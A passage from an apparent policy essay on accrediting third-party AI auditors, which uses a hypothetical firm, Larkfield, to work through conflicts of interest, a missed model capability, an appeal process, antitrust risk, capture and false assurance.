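Larkfield submits the documents in the table. The accreditor then chooses three of Larkfield's finished audits, using the mix that Kalkar and colleagues recommend: one chosen at random, one with high stakes, and one that drew a credible complaint. Larkfield's contracts let the accreditor read the files under the same secrecy rules as Larkfield. The panel's four members are two people from other evaluators, a security tester from a bank, and a university biologist. Larkfield can object to any of them before the review but does not.

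Larkfield states in its application that its largest client supplies $1.2 million, or 20 per cent of its income. The scheme's limit for a single client is 25 per cent, which is looser than in accounting because there are so few frontier developers. But Larkfield's accounts also show $900,000 from a company that trains security staff and is owned by the same client. Together the two contracts make up 35 per cent of Larkfield's income.

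The panel has to raise this in the interview before relying on it, as GANHRI's committee must with damaging information. Larkfield explains that a separate team does the training. That may keep the auditors out of daily contact with the client's managers, but the firm would still lose a third of its income if the client left.

The panel defers its decision for six months. Unlike a human rights institution up for renewal, Larkfield has no status to keep in the meantime, so a deferral works like a temporary refusal. The scheme should let newcomers appeal against any deferral longer than six months, which GANHRI does not allow.

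Larkfield gives up the training contract. Its income falls to $5.1 million and the client's share to 23.5 per cent, just under the limit. The panel waits for the signed termination and new accounts, because the Egyptian case showed the problem with crediting reforms that were only promised.

In the proficiency tests, Larkfield finds seven of eight planted faults in the network work and three of eight in the biological work. Seven of eight is weaker evidence than it looks, because an auditor that normally finds 60 per cent of such faults would do at least that well about 11 per cent of the time. The panel therefore also relies on the audit files, which are sound. It accredits Larkfield for network tests for two years and refuses accreditation for the biological work, for which the firm has only one specialist. The accreditor publishes both decisions with its reasons.

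### The missed fault and the appeal

Ten months later, Larkfield reports that a client's new model cannot break into a typical company network without human help. After the client releases the model, outside researchers give it a common debugging tool, and the model breaks in.

One miss does not prove that Larkfield is careless. Suppose that 80 per cent of accredited auditors are careful and miss one serious fault in ten, while the other 20 per cent are careless and miss four in ten. The chance that an auditor which has just missed a fault is careless is:

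(0.2 × 0.4) / ((0.2 × 0.4) + (0.8 × 0.1)) = 0.5

The miss raises the chance from 20 to 50 per cent. That justifies opening the files but not withdrawing accreditation.

The accreditor opens a special review. Larkfield's original plan included a test with debugging software. The client cut the time for the audit from four weeks to ten days, Larkfield dropped the test, and its report mentioned neither change. The panel might have excused Larkfield for missing a fault that no known test would have found, but it cannot excuse the failure to disclose the dropped test, because readers assumed the report covered more than it did.

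Kalkar and colleagues would call such an audit materially deficient and make the auditor repeat the analysis at its own expense. The panel orders Larkfield to do this and suspends it from all network tests for six months. The panel has no power over the client, which caused the problem by cutting the time, but it can publish what happened.

Larkfield appeals to three people from outside the trade. The scheme does not require it to have supporters, because GANHRI's requirement for them favours institutions with friends on the Bureau. Otherwise the appeal follows GANHRI's procedure, under which a decision can be overturned if the reasons given for it are too incomplete to support it.

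Larkfield argues that its other files were sound and that the panel never explained why the suspension covered every kind of network test. The appeal body agrees and sends the case back to the panel. Larkfield also produces an email in which the client asked it to leave the shorter schedule out of the report. The appeal body is not allowed to consider new evidence, so it passes the email to the panel unread. The email counts against Larkfield because it shows that the client influenced the report. The panel limits the suspension to the kind of test that Larkfield dropped, but extends it to nine months.

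GANHRI's procedure also lets the Bureau ask for changes to the General Observations. In this example, the appeal body uses the same power to request a rule that every report state how much of the planned time the auditor received.

If the panel had only warned Larkfield, a hospital that had relied on the report could have appealed. The scheme adds this right of appeal, which has no counterpart at GANHRI.

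### Three ways to divide the decision

Larkfield's story leaves open whether the panel makes the final decision. There are three main possibilities.

| Version | Who decides | Who reads finished audits | Needs a new law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers decide | A committee of accredited auditors | The same committee, where contracts allow | No |
| Peers advise a public agency | The agency | Peers, and the agency if it has the staff | Not in California |
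| Peers judge independence and inspectors re-examine audits | A separate board, which needs a pass from both | Inspectors with a legal right of access | Yes |

The first version is closest to GANHRI and the quickest to start. It is also the weakest, because Larkfield's competitors would decide whether Larkfield could work. The committee might struggle to fill four seats because so few evaluators have no shared clients.

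In the second, peers write a recommendation and the agency can reject it if it publishes its reasons. California's Government Operations Agency could try this soon, since SB 813 lets it set the application procedure. The agency could overrule a panel that protected a friend or punished a rival. But if none of its staff had tested a frontier model, it would have little basis for disagreeing on a technical point and would probably approve nearly everything the panel sent. Employing even two or three experienced evaluators would make it much better able to use its power to refuse.

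The third version has peers apply the tests in the table, most of which an accountant or a lawyer could apply, and keeps them from the audit files, where their expertise would help most. The argument for this is secrecy. Contracts and payrolls contain few details of how a model works, so an evaluator that works for OpenAI could read those of an auditor at Anthropic. The audit files are full of such details, so a public inspector with a legal duty of confidentiality is a safer reader. Inspectors could hire former evaluators, or consult current ones on a narrow question without giving them a vote.

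This version would be most likely to catch Larkfield's dropped test. Inspectors could select the audit for review without waiting for an accident, compare the plan with the report, and demand the client's emails. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that a second auditor with the same access could repeat a finished audit, which would test the conclusion as well as the paperwork. This version would take longer to set up, because legislators would have to create the inspectorate and define its access. A state could begin with the second version and add inspectors later if the first contracts gave the accreditor a right to read the files.

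### Cartels and antitrust law

A committee of auditors could set the entry standard so high that few newcomers qualified, and its members could then charge more for their work. This could happen without any secret agreement, since established firms may sincerely believe that newcomers are not good enough.

American antitrust law treats this as a serious risk even when the committee has official powers. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board made up mostly of practising dentists had driven other providers out of teeth whitening. The Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active members of the trade is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. A state that handed accreditation to AI auditors without supervising them would therefore expose them to lawsuits, which is a strong argument against the first version.

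*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) says that third-party auditing avoids several antitrust concerns for AI companies, which can each show secrets to an auditor without showing them to one another. It does not cover auditors who judge their own competitors.

Reviewers should also not learn what a rival charges. In Larkfield's case, the accreditor's staff could have worked out the 35 per cent and given the panel only that figure. To check whether the entry standard is protecting members from competition, the accreditor could make them take the same proficiency tests as applicants. If members failed about as often as the auditors they turned away, the standard would be too high or the panel unfair.

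### Capture and politics

AI companies could capture the scheme through the people who run it, many of whom will have worked for them or hope to. Brundage and colleagues want the oversight body's board to have significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries. A majority of outsiders would be safer, because insiders could outvote a minority on every hard case. Kalkar and colleagues would keep companies and auditors out of the fund's governance but let them advise on technical requirements.

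In the second design, the fund administrator would have its own governance but sit under the oversight body. This would save money, but if the companies or a government gained control of the oversight body, they could influence both the list of auditors and the money. Two unconnected organisations would cost more, but it would be harder to control both.

Governments may be the greater danger. A government could press the accreditor to reject evaluators it dislikes, or to accredit lenient ones because it wants its AI companies to grow. The SEC replaced nearly all the members of the American accounting regulator, which shows how quickly control of an overseer can change. Brundage and colleagues propose giving several governments the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single one controls the body. This would help against pressure from one government, but the governments could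 trade favours, much as India's commission found four fellow institutions to back its challenge. Publishing the reasons for every decision would make such deals harder to defend, though it would not prevent them.

### The cost to small auditors

Suppose an application takes 60 working days. Larkfield's 24 employees together work about 5,300 days a year, so applying would take about 1 per cent of their time. It would take 7 per cent of the time of a group of four. Fees, secure computers and travel would widen the difference.

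An expensive accreditation scheme would worsen the inequality that already exists in AI auditing. Adan and colleagues cite surveys showing that auditing is concentrated in well-resourced places and that people from the Global South are under-represented among those who evaluate AI's effects on society.

Kalkar and colleagues would adjust the requirements to an auditor's size. A small auditor could show careful written procedures and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of a compliance department. It could also join a consortium in which one organisation was responsible for the whole audit. Kalkar and colleagues also propose a pooled fund that would set money aside for new entrants. These are good ways to deal with the problem of paperwork, but proficiency requirements should not be relaxed for small auditors, because a fault they miss does as much harm as one missed by a large auditor.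 The accreditor could make the proficiency tests free and pay reviewers from the fund.

### False assurance

Accreditation may lead people to trust audits more than they should. Under the earlier assumptions, an auditor picked at random misses 16 per cent of serious faults. If the accreditor removed most of the careless auditors, so that 95 per cent of those left were careful, the figure would fall to 11.5 per cent. That would be an improvement, but a hospital would still be wrong to read "accredited" as "safe", because even careful auditors miss one serious fault in ten.

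The accreditor can limit the misunderstanding by controlling how auditors use its name. It could mark Larkfield's certificate as covering only network tests and print an expiry date on it. Each audit could also include the short public statement that Kalkar and colleagues recommend, which gives the version tested, the result and the limits.

Clear wording does not stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) compared audit systems in various industries and found accreditation in every system where the audited company chose and paid its auditor. It also warned that an audit may differ little from an internal review if the company picks the auditor, sets the scope and faces few consequences.

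The same numbers show why. If 5 per cent of accredited auditors are careless and a company that wants a lenient audit can find out which, it will choose one that misses 40 per cent of serious faults, however good the others are. If auditors were assigned at random, as in the Gujarat trial, the company's auditor would miss 11.5 per cent on average. Random assignment would therefore do more than accreditation to protect people from the companies most anxious to avoid a strict audit, but it needs accreditation to provide a list of auditors fit to be assigned.
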